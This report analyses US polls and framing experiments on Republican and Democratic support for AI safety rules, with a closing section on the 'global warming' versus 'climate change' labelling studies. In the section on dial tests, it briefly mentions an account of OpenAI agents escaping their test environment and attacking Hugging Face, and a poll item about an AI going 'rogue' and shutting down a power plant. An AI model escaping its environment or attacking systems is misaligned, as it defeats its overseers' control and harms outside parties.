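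Two months earlier, Trump had mocked the word "guardrails" and claimed that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. He may have changed his mind, or he may prefer limits that he negotiates himself. The second explanation fits his September posts, in which he wrote that the guardrail AI needed was a strong president. An agreement between two presidents gives Congress no new power and doesn't require Trump to admit that Amodei was right.

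## What Republican voters tell pollsters about AI safety

For more than a year before Trump called the dangers of AI a hoax, most Republican voters told pollsters they wanted rules for AI. They gave similar answers in the weeks after his posts. How much they care is less clear, because the size of the majority depends a good deal on the question asked.

### The main polls

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 79% of Republicans supported keeping rules for "AI safety and data security", compared with 88% of Democrats, Vigers and Lall reported. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit concerned with American strength in technology.

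Pew measured concern about AI rather than support for rules. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found that half of each party felt more concerned than excited about AI. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but the share who felt this way had fallen nine points since 2023, while the share of Democrats had risen.

Several other pollsters asked about regulation. In March 2025, 62% of voters, including a majority of Republicans, wanted strict rules even if they held back innovation somewhat, according to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*. For the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), University of Maryland researchers presented the public that summer with detailed proposals and arguments on both sides. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial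 Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of interviews with mostly the same people. *AI Toplines*, from a June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, a group that studies and polls on advanced AI, has the longest list of questions.

| Date | Sponsor | Sample | Question | Republicans | Democrats | Contains "AI safety"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Change Research | 2,299 registered voters | "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" | Majority in favour | Larger majority in favour | No |
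| 2025 | Gallup and SCSP, reported by Vigers and Lall | US adults | "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI develops more slowly | 79% | 88% | **Yes** |
| June 2025 | Pew, reported by Anderson and Bishop | 5,023 adults | Does more use of AI in daily life make you "more concerned than excited"? | 50% | 51% | No |
| July–August 2025 | Program for Public Consultation | 1,202 adults | "Require pre-testing for any new AI program" that makes important decisions about people | 84% | 81% | No |
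| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adults | Has the government done "too little" to regulate AI, too much, or about the right amount? | 53% too little | 77% too little | No |
| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults | Same question | 58% too little | 80% too little | No |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | "Focus more on AI safety review" or "Focus more on AI opportunity"? | 62% safety review | 74% safety review | **Yes** |
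| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Same | "Regulatory guardrails" or "No regulation"? | 77% guardrails | 82% guardrails | No |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Same | "Do you support or oppose government safety testing on AI models?" | 65% support | 56% support | No |

The party columns aren't strictly comparable. Pew and Annenberg count independents who lean towards a party as members of it, while the AI Policy Institute counts only people who call themselves Republicans or Democrats.

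Only two of these questions contain the phrase "AI safety", and Republicans trailed Democrats on both, by 9 and 12 points. The phrase is a poor explanation for these gaps, because the widest gaps in the table are on Annenberg's question, which doesn't use it. Annenberg asked whether "the government" had done enough. In 2026 that meant Trump's government, so a Republican who answered "too little" was also criticising a Republican president.

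The AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between "AI safety review" and "AI opportunity", a choice similar to the one Vance offered in Paris. Republicans rejected "AI opportunity", Vance's side, by 62% to 23%. But the institute also explained that a safety review would look for things like bioweapons and nuclear attacks, so respondents were judging that description as well as the phrase.

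### How wording moves the answer

The AI Policy Institute asked eight questions about federal oversight, and support ranged from 59% to 78% overall and from 61% to 77% among Republicans. Differences in wording probably explain some of the range but can't explain all of it, because the questions covered different policies.

Support was highest when people chose between no regulation and guardrails to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control. Neither option mentioned any cost of regulation. Support was lowest for a milder policy, letting government experts test models for national security risks. That question included the critics' argument that testing could slow American AI development and give the government too much influence over private companies.

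A forced-choice question makes people pick one of two options. This stops them from supporting everything that sounds nice, but the result depends on the alternative offered. The institute's survey asked about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's. When the alternative was no regulation, 56% of Republicans chose the ban, but when it was guardrails, only 18% did. A campaigner could cite the same survey to claim that most Republicans want a ban or that few do.

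Another problem is agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, especially on subjects they haven't thought about. The institute's highest figures came from three statements that people could only agree or disagree with. For example, 83% of Republicans agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The pollsters mentioned no drawback, and it is hard to imagine why anyone would disagree. Another statement combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. A Republican who accepted the first but distrusted Congress had no good answer.

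One-sided descriptions can distort results more than either of these. In May 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants AI regulation. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 71% of them said the law should require independent security testing of the most advanced systems. That question was fair and offered three clear options. A less fair question asked about oversight of "Big Tech companies" and paired a quotation from David Sacks, "We've got to let the private sector cook", with one from Scott Bessent about making sure "that things stay safe". Republicans preferred Bessent's by 71% to 12%. A third question offered a safety review like the one for new medicines, government approval before release, or "neither". The first two options both involved the government checking models before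 release, so it isn't surprising that 91% of Republicans chose one of them.

The University of Maryland researchers gave people five arguments for compulsory testing and five against, all reviewed by experts from each side. Republicans found most of the arguments on both sides convincing. The most persuasive objection, which convinced 73% of them, was that federal bureaucrats could insert their own bias into the tests. This is essentially the "woke AI" complaint, yet 84% of Republicans still supported the testing. The least persuasive argument in favour was that AI treats racial minorities, older people and women worse, but it still convinced 77% of Republicans, almost the same share as among Democrats. Conservative voters seem to mind the subject of bias much less than conservative politicians do.

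This method also has a weakness, because few voters will ever spend 20 minutes reading a balanced briefing on AI. The survey is a better guide to what Republicans might think after a good debate than to what they think now.

### The cost of losing to China

The hardest test of support for AI regulation is a question that mentions the drawback its opponents care about most. In March 2026 the pollster Scott Rasmussen asked voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Napolitan News Service (2026) reported that only 43% called limited regulation the bigger risk, while 33% chose strict rules and nearly a quarter weren't sure. Among Republicans, 48% called limited regulation the bigger risk, compared with 42% of Democrats.

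Change Research asked 2,702 voters a similar question in April. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still preferred stricter rules. Republicans were less supportive of them than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In the firm's 2025 survey, 80% of Republicans thought preserving America's lead over China was a worthwhile goal, compared with 53% of Democrats.

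Fewer Republican voters support regulation when pollsters mention China, but a majority still do. This suggests that Vance's argument that rules would give China the lead sways some Republican voters but hasn't persuaded most of them.

### Who pays for the polls

Many of these surveys come from groups that want regulation. *New Polling*, which presented an earlier set of the AI Policy Institute's results, quoted a lobbyist at the AI Policy Network who said they showed "why we need AI legislation now". A sponsor like this can choose which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline, so it can favor its position without falsifying anything.

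*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on its June survey, describes parts of that survey inaccurately. According to one chart heading, every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans. But the institute's own tables show Republican support for oversight between 61% and 64% on four forced choices, and only 49% of Republicans supported a proposal for shared standards with other countries. The report also gives the widest gap between the parties as 11 points, on export controls, but the gap was 17 points when people chose between a temporary ban and no regulation. Finally, it describes each option as paired with its strongest objection, which isn't true of the question that produced the 78% figure.

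The institute published the full wording and results, so anyone can check its claims. Pollsters with less at stake have also found large Republican majorities. In a Fox News survey run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm, 77% of Republicans thought AI rules should put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). "Protecting the public interest" is easy to favour, so the exact figure means little, but Fox News isn't an obvious source of bias towards regulation.

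### When a gap between the parties is noise

The AI Policy Institute calls the differences between the parties "negligible" and cites support for the off switch, which was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans. Whether that five-point gap reflects a real difference depends on the margin of error, which is how far a result could easily be from the truth because of who happened to be in the sample.

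The institute states a margin of ±4.2 points for all 1,007 respondents. A party subgroup is smaller, so its margin is larger. Margins grow with the square root of the reduction in size, so for a group of about 350 people the calculation is:

4.2 × √(1,007 ÷ 350) ≈ 7.1 points

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, so the margin of error for each group is about ±7 points when opinion is evenly split. Chance affects the result less when nearly everyone agrees, so the margin shrinks to about ±4.6 points for the Democrats' 88% and ±5.4 points for the Republicans' 83%.

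Both figures could be off, so the gap between them is less certain than either one. Its margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins:

√(4.6² + 5.4²) ≈ 7.1 points

The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 12 points with Democrats ahead to 2 points with Republicans ahead, so the five-point difference may be noise. The parties may still disagree, since a real gap of ten points would also fit the result. By the same method, the 12-point gap on "AI safety review" has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is probably real, and Annenberg's gap of more than 20 points certainly is.

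Some pollsters publish these subgroup margins. Ipsos (2026) gives ±2.9 points for its full August sample of 1,215 and ±5.6 for the 324 Republicans in it, which matches the formula above. AP-NORC (2026) gives ±5.9 for 412 Republicans. Even in these polls, a seven-point gap between the parties could be due to chance when each party is evenly divided.

The calculation also assumes that pollsters chose people at random. Pew and Annenberg use panels recruited that way, but the AI Policy Institute and the University of Maryland used online panels that people sign up for. Volunteers may differ from other voters in ways the margin of error doesn't measure, such as being more comfortable with technology.

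### Before and after the "hoax" posts

Nobody appears to have asked Republicans the same question about AI rules before and after 14 September 2026. Annenberg repeated its question, but both rounds were before Trump's posts. Reuters and Ipsos also repeated a question, but it was about using AI to choose military targets, and the earlier poll was more than a year old. It is therefore impossible to measure directly whether Trump changed his voters' minds.

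*Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, is the nearest thing to a test of whether Trump's posts changed his supporters' views. It doesn't name its sponsor. When asked what they prioritised most on AI, 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% chose innovation. Three months earlier, 62% had preferred the AI Policy Institute's "AI safety review" to "AI opportunity". The two questions are too different for the 11-point rise to show that Trump's posts backfired. But 73% would be a very surprising result if he had persuaded most of his supporters overnight that the dangers were invented.

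Reuters and Ipsos polled voters over six days ending on 5 October and found that 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats supported stricter government regulation of AI, according to the Taiwanese outlet Yam News (2026). A third of Republicans thought the administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough. These figures are close to those from Annenberg's summer poll, in which 58% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats said the government had done too little. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders describe another October poll that also found worries about AI in both parties.

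A collapse in Republican support looks unlikely, but a moderate fall is quite possible. With about 350 Republicans in each of two polls, a change of nearly ten points could be due to chance even if the wording were identical. Trump may also have changed the views of only some groups, such as voters who follow him on Truth Social.

The September poll may help explain why his posts didn't have a larger effect. While 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, with 18% disapproving and 42% unsure. Many seem not to have connected their opinion of AI with their opinion of him yet. The day after he called the danger a hoax, 28% of Republicans said that he prioritised safety. Some of his supporters may have avoided a conflict by assuming that he agreed with them.

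This could change if Trump keeps talking about the subject. An elite cue influences only people who have heard it and know which position it signals for their side, and in September many Republicans apparently lacked that knowledge.

### Why broad support need not produce laws

One reason Congress hasn't passed AI rules, even though three-quarters of Republicans want them, is that very few voters rank AI among their main concerns. In a July 2026 survey for Puck (2026), only 4% named it as the first or second most important issue facing the country. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that of 3,008 voters polled, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

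People sound much more worried when a pollster raises the subject. In a Fox News poll, 77% of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. As with the exit polls, the two results are compatible, and a senator can safely ignore the AI views of someone who votes on grocery prices. Jain compares this to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, when polls didn't yet show how much the ruling would hurt Republicans. An AI disaster might have a similar effect, though legislation written in a hurry afterwards might not be very good.

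Republicans also had little reason to fear losing votes to Democrats on the issue. The day after Trump's main post, Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that a New York Times/Siena poll had found voters slightly more likely to trust Republicans than Democrats on AI. Earlier in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center had asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. According to its report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, voters were most likely to answer "about the same" on AI regulation. A legislator who works hard on an AI bill can't expect much credit from people who see no difference between the parties.

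The headline figures also overstate voters' commitment to the rules. Most Republicans in the University of Maryland survey found every argument against testing convincing, and the result was 84% only because they found the arguments in favour even more convincing. These people could change their minds if one side advertised more than the other, as could the quarter of voters who weren't sure how to weigh regulation against the risk from China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that in a September poll for Politico, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind.

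People who agree on the need for AI rules disagree about who should write and enforce them. In Gallup's survey, 97% of Americans thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but 54% wanted the government to make them and 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set, with some choosing both. For testing, 72% wanted independent experts and 48% wanted the government. Most bills in Congress would give the government a large part in testing.

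Republicans are also divided over the role of the states. Annenberg found that 47% wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI, 15% preferred the states, and 37% weren't sure. But only 20% of Republicans told the AI Policy Institute that states shouldn't be allowed to regulate AI at all, and nearly half wanted states to be free to act until Congress passes a law. This is roughly the position Senator Blackburn took in 2025, and it leaves open how good the federal law would have to be.

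Trust in the regulator also differs by party. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Pew found that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Only 36% of Democrats did, although they are keener on regulation. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union. Republicans' trust might not last under a Democratic president.

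## Experiments on how AI risk is described

Nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment that changes only the label on an AI safety measure and reports the results by party. Pollsters haven't in this way compared "AI safety" with "AI security", "standards" or "guardrails", or "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". This is the most important gap in the evidence, because such a test could show how much of conservatives' hostility is to the wording.

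Most researchers have tested emphasis by giving people different arguments about AI and measuring how their responses changed. This helps to explain what persuades conservatives but doesn't isolate the effect of the phrase "AI safety".

### The missing label test

In a simple experiment, a pollster would describe the testing of powerful AI models before release, calling it "AI safety testing" for a random half of respondents and "AI security testing" for the rest. If fewer Republicans supported it when it was called "safety testing", only the word or chance could explain the difference.

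Ruling out chance takes a lot of people. Suppose about 70% of Republicans support the tests, and the pollster wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the two wordings. The number of Republicans needed for each wording is roughly:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,300

The 1.96 limits false alarms to one in 20, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To learn whether the word affects Republicans five points more than Democrats, the pollster would need about 2,600 people in each of four groups, or more than 10,000 in all. Academics have run AI experiments of that size, but smaller trials could easily miss the effect. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered a trial on identity and views about AI, and calculated that with 600 to 800 participants it could reliably detect a gap between identity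 groups only if the gap was about half a standard deviation or larger, which is more than 20 points on a typical yes-or-no question.

In the closest thing to a test of labels, researchers in 2018 asked 2,000 Americans whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", chosen at random, should be "carefully managed". The choice of term made no clear difference, although respondents did distinguish between similar terms elsewhere in the survey. When researchers asked which of ten products used "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", again chosen at random, the term affected the answers for nine of the ten. However, 82% of Americans agreed that the technology should be carefully managed, which left little room for a better word to raise support, and none of these terms had the partisan history that "AI safety" has now.

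Wording can still change how people imagine AI. In a pilot survey for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people each read one of five definitions of AI. One of the two most effective definitions described AI as a computer process for finding patterns in data, and its readers became less inclined to think of AI as conscious. The term "super intelligence" might have the opposite effect, but this seems to be untested.

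When Trump was promoting the new term before the midterms, Lotz (2026) warned in *Trump has a new target* that changing the words might not change the politics. Two months after Trump's order, the CNN analyst Harry Enten found that people in every state still searched for "artificial intelligence" more than "super intelligence", according to Charles (2026) in *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*. Search figures show whether people have adopted a word, not whether it affects their opinions. In an October poll, more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos (2026) in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. Voters might also dislike Trump's choice of name, but the poll didn't test it as a new label for existing AI, because "superintelligent" usually describes systems far more capable than today's.

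Polls that ask about several policies also don't show whether Republicans prefer "security" to "safety". In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 71% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats supported cybersecurity requirements for AI developers, while 61% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats supported government-led safety standards. These are different policies, and six-point gaps between the parties could be due to chance in a survey of that size.

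*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes a little closer to testing the word "safety". People in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, saw proposals for regulation that combined several features at random, so that the effect of each feature could be measured. They preferred proposals to strengthen safety over proposals to strengthen innovation, and ideology made no clear difference to their support for regulation. The experiment compared two different aims rather than two names for the same aim, and a result from seven countries may not hold for American conservatives. Still, a proposal could evidently be popular with safety as its stated purpose.

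### Warnings, hopes and fears

In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University ran an experiment with about 3,000 Americans. One group read a mock news article of around 400 words about AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education. Another read a matching article about AI's risks, and a control group read only a short definition of AI.

The article on risks made people's expectations of AI 0.80 points more negative on a seven-point scale, and the article on benefits made them 0.40 points more positive. The articles changed opinions about policy less. The article on risks made people rate federal regulation as 0.21 points more important, while the article on benefits didn't reliably lower that rating. Optimistic speeches like Vance's may therefore make people like AI more without making them want fewer rules.

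These effects could be partly an artefact of the method. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which may be why the control group, which had no article to read, ended up with 1,330 people while the other two had 829 and 877. The people who remained in those two groups may differ from those who were removed. Each article also covered several subjects, so it is impossible to tell whether lost jobs, surveillance or unfeeling robots had the most effect. The researchers left differences between demographic groups to future work.

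Shorter messages have had smaller effects. In an earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, support for developing AI was 59% among people who read one sentence about how it could improve lives, 55% among those who read that it "could spell the end of humanity", and 58% among those who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. If a sentence about the end of humanity lowered support by only three points, swapping "safety" for "security" probably won't change it much, unless people take the word as a sign of which party the idea belongs to.

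Another experiment, with about 1,200 Americans, compared the effects of fearful, hopeful and mixed appeals about existential risk against a control group. The fearful appeal raised people's sense of the risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. But the hopeful appeal increased support for regulation the most, because it also made people more confident that regulation would work.

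### Which dangers people find compelling

Campaigners ran the best-known message test to find out which dangers would move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports their October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

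Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. Messages about weapons did moderately well, mainly because of Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This is one of the few party differences in the research on AI messages, and it suggests that the subject of security appeals to conservatives, though the word "security" may not have the same appeal.

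The method has an important limitation. In its simplest form, a message's score is:

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores of the 18 messages sum to zero and could look the same whether all the messages were persuasive or none were. A low score means only that people found the other messages more compelling, not that talking about extinction reduces support for AI rules. The experiment with fearful and hopeful appeals found that talking about extinction increases support.

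One poor message can also lower a whole theme's average score. The mental health messages scored badly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was zero, the middle of the scale. The existential risk theme also had only three messages, so better writing might have raised its score. But Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme generally mattered more than how a message presented it.

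The survey paper argues that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them. In the experiment with fearful and hopeful appeals, people who read about existential risk became more likely to look for information about it and discuss it, which is hard to reconcile with avoidance. The two findings could both be right, because a paid participant has to read an alarming essay that someone scrolling on a phone would skip.

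People also seem to judge messages and laws differently. Loss of control may be a poor slogan, but voters still want a law to cover it. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. In it, 70% of voters wanted major penalties for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% wanted them if an AI system went "rogue" and shut down a power plant.

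### What dial tests can suggest

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested longer arguments on small groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions, in which participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they reacted to each part of a message.

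The July script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August script, the firm replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them.

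This fits the idea that many conservatives object to the people behind AI safety. Someone who suspects Amodei profits from fear can dismiss his forecast more easily than an attack that has already happened. Engagious also found that conservatives accepted government regulation only "grudgingly" and were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation". Participants supported the firm's six proposals, including a "kill switch" and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

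These are useful hypotheses, but groups like these can't measure the size of an effect. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part. If a group contained eight conservative men, one man changing his mind would move support by 12.5 percentage points. The participants also talked to one another, so a confident speaker could have influenced the rest.

The firm also cannot be sure that the Hugging Face story caused the change. The August script included an admission that the risks sounded like Hollywood science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanising. No group heard the July script in August for comparison. The firm also tested a techno-optimist script, but said that it contained many weak arguments, which made it fairly easy for the safety script to do better.

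Some of the conservative men feared that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. But in the AI Policy Institute's much larger survey, only about half of Republicans supported even shared standards with other countries. The men may not have been typical, or the discussion of China may have persuaded them. A proper experiment could settle the question about messengers by splitting a few thousand conservatives into two equal groups and showing one the executives' warnings and the other the Hugging Face story.

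### Quotations without names and policies without leaders

Toscano and Stone showed voters quotations about AI from five public figures, in random order and without naming the speakers, and asked whether they agreed.

| Speaker (hidden from voters) | Gist of the quotation | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must use moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and installs a rich elite | 44% |
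| Sam Altman | AI will speed up scientific progress and improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation, not a risk to fear | 32% |

The Pope's lead isn't surprising, because he asked for little that anyone could object to. Hawley's statement was the harshest of the five but still did better than the three optimistic ones. Almost as many people disagreed with Andreessen (31%) as agreed with him. The published figures combine voters of all parties, so they don't show whether Republicans preferred Hawley's populism to Sacks's case for deregulation. The quotations also differ in subject, tone and length, so the gaps between them can't be attributed to any one phrase.

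Hiding the speakers' names let respondents judge the words alone, but in politics people usually know who is speaking. To measure the effect of a name, researchers would have to reveal it to a random half of the respondents. Nobody appears to have published such a test with a party leader and an AI policy. It could show whether Republicans turn against an AI safety law when they learn that Trump opposes it, or support one when they learn that he wants it.

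Mitchell (2026), in *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order*, reported a May poll in which 82% of voters wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety and 4% were opposed. The poll had no version of the question that left out the White House, so the pollsters couldn't tell whether mentioning it increased support. The result does show that a proposal can be popular when it involves both "safety" and a Republican White House.

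The closest experiment is another part of Toscano and Stone's survey, which asked each voter about one hypothetical candidate for Congress and randomly varied the candidate's party and position on AI. The candidate wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children, limit state AI laws, or speed up permits for data centres' power supplies. Trump voters and Harris voters both favoured candidates who supported liability. In the 17 states where Trump did best, Republican voters penalised Republican candidates who wanted to limit state laws, but in the states where he did worst, Republican voters favoured such candidates.

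The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary poll. But only about 1,000 people saw each of the six combinations of party and position, and the groups for each state and party were far smaller. People are also poor judges of what would change their vote, as the researchers acknowledged. An unnamed Republican candidate is also a much weaker cue than Trump.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) tested a different kind of party cue. Respondents were told about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates, then asked for their views on AI regulation. Among 1,477 respondents who, on average, clearly favoured Republicans, 41% wanted to stop the development and use of powerful AI systems immediately, at least temporarily. The experiment did not test whether support for regulation depends on who proposes it.

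Two other studies give reason to expect party cues to matter. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of legislators, found broad bipartisan support for early AI policy, when the subject had no established partisan cues. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracked opinion daily, found that Republicans' support for developing AI overtook Democrats' in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The author suggested that people may support powerful technologies more when their own party is in charge. Other events that winter, including Musk's alliance with Trump, could also explain the change.

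### Concern, support and action

A message can make people worry about AI without making them act. In the largest of these experiments, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). They randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about AI, automation and the economy, or to read nothing. They then asked whether politicians should intervene and whether participants would sign a petition on Change.org.

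The balanced statement raised demand for government intervention by 4 points but lowered willingness to sign a petition by about 3. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention the most, by 6.7 points, and its readers supported a robot tax more than readers of the optimistic statement did. The optimistic statement lowered overall demand for intervention. Yet all three statements increased support for redistribution, education policies and the regulation of large technology companies by small and similar amounts, which suggests that wanting the government to act on AI is different from wanting a particular law.

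Saying and doing were even further apart. Almost 43% of participants said that they would sign a petition, but only about 3% actually did.

| Message | Concern about AI | Support for rules | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful appeal on existential risk | Largest rise | Rose | More likely to seek information and discuss it |
| Hopeful appeal on existential risk | Smaller rise | Largest rise | More likely to seek information and discuss it |
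| Article on AI's risks | Expectations 0.80 points worse (of 7) | Up 0.21 points (of 7) | Not measured |
| Article on AI's benefits | Expectations 0.40 points better (of 7) | No reliable change | Not measured |
| Pessimistic political statement | 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses | Up 6.7 points | No similar fall |
| Balanced political statement | 5.5 points more likely to mention job losses | Up 4 points | About 3 points less likely to sign |
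| Optimistic political statement | 2.9 points less likely to mention job losses | Down 2.6 points | About 3 points less likely to sign |

All changes are relative to a control group. The last three rows come from Battiston and colleagues, who found similar patterns in all three countries. The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who started out positive about AI, and the optimistic one on people who started out negative, so the statements brought opinions closer together. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue, but the speaker was fictional, and a speech by Trump or Kamala Harris could easily push people apart.

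The same problem affects the finding that jobs are the most compelling theme. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues noticed that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. Many thought retraining was their own responsibility. A message about jobs may therefore outperform other slogans and still lead people to retrain rather than contact their senator.

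### The advice to avoid "AI safety"

Safe to Say, a website that offers to test advocates' messages, advises them to avoid "AI safety" as a label because "the term is being politically coded as partisan". It recommends talking about standards and saying that every industry except AI has to meet safety standards, so the suggested message still uses the word "safety".

The site claims that changing a single word can reduce support by nine points, and cites a study of 60,000 people in which replacing "ban" with "standards" shifted support by 9 to 20 points. Even if the figures are right, they don't apply to "AI safety". A ban stops companies from building something, while standards regulate how they build it, so people who prefer standards may be responding to the difference in policy rather than the wording.

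Safe to Say tests its recommendations on simulated audiences of congressional staff, reporters and voters. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions about those people. If it reflects commentary that describes "AI safety" as partisan, simulated conservatives may dislike the phrase even if most real ones don't. Polls give little sign that ordinary Republicans dislike it, since large majorities of them have supported measures that pollsters described with those words.

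The advice may be sounder for politicians and their staff, because they have heard Cruz, Sacks and Trump attack AI safety campaigners and have more to lose by appearing to side with them. None of the experiments on messages tested legislators, so this is a guess too. If correct, it would help explain why Republican governors defended their AI laws as "commonsense protections" without using the phrase "AI safety".

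No experiment so far supports replacing "AI safety" with another broad term, such as "AI security" or "AI standards". Naming a specific measure is more promising. Conservatives in the dial tests preferred concrete proposals to regulation in general, and a phrase like "bioweapons testing" can't be mistaken for a speech filter. The evidence for this is also thin, but it at least comes from conservatives.

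## What relabelling did in climate, tax and health policy

Researchers have tested how labels affect opinion on climate change, carbon charges and Barack Obama's health-care law, but not on AI. They gave random groups of people different names for the same, or nearly the same, thing and compared the answers by party. In the early climate and tax experiments, changing the name shifted Republicans' answers a great deal and Democrats' hardly at all. Later climate tests mostly found much smaller effects or none. Any conclusion about AI drawn from these results rests on analogy, because people may not react to "AI safety" as they do to "tax".

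### "Global warming" and "climate change"

In 2002 the Republican strategist Frank Luntz urged the Bush administration to say "climate change" because "global warming" had "catastrophic connotations" (quoted in Stefkovics and Zenovitz, 2023, *Global warming vs. climate change frames*). He expected the milder term to make people worry less.

Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, tested the two terms on 2,267 Americans in 2009. Among Republicans, 44.0% believed that "global warming" had been happening, but 60.2% believed that "climate change" had. Democrats barely differed, at 86.9% and 86.4%. The gap between the parties was therefore:

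"Global warming": 86.9 − 44.0 = 42.9 points

"Climate change": 86.4 − 60.2 = 26.2 points

The change of term cut the gap by 16.7 points, or 39%. It also worked against Luntz's purpose, since his preferred term made Republicans more willing to accept that there was a problem. The psychologists thought the terms had different effects because "global warming" implies rising temperatures, so any cold spell seems to refute it, while "climate change" fits all kinds of weather.

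The experiment was flawed because it changed the meaning of the question as well as the label. One version asked whether the world's temperature had been "going up", and the other asked whether it had been "changing". A Republican who thought the world was cooling could honestly say no to the first and yes to the second. Scientists also use "global warming" and "climate change" to mean slightly different things.

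*Questionnaire design effects in climate change surveys* (Schuldt, Roh and Schwarz, 2015) reports a 2012 survey that repeated the original question. A national survey in October 2016 dropped the question's extra words and asked only whether "global warming" or "climate change" was really happening. The effect was smaller but still there.

| Survey year | Republicans who believed in "global warming" | Republicans who believed in "climate change" | Democrats (same order) | Party gap (same order) |
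|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 44.0% | 60.2% | 86.9%, 86.4% | 42.9, 26.2 points |
| 2012 | 46.2% | 59.1% | 79.9%, 81.6% | 33.7, 22.5 points |
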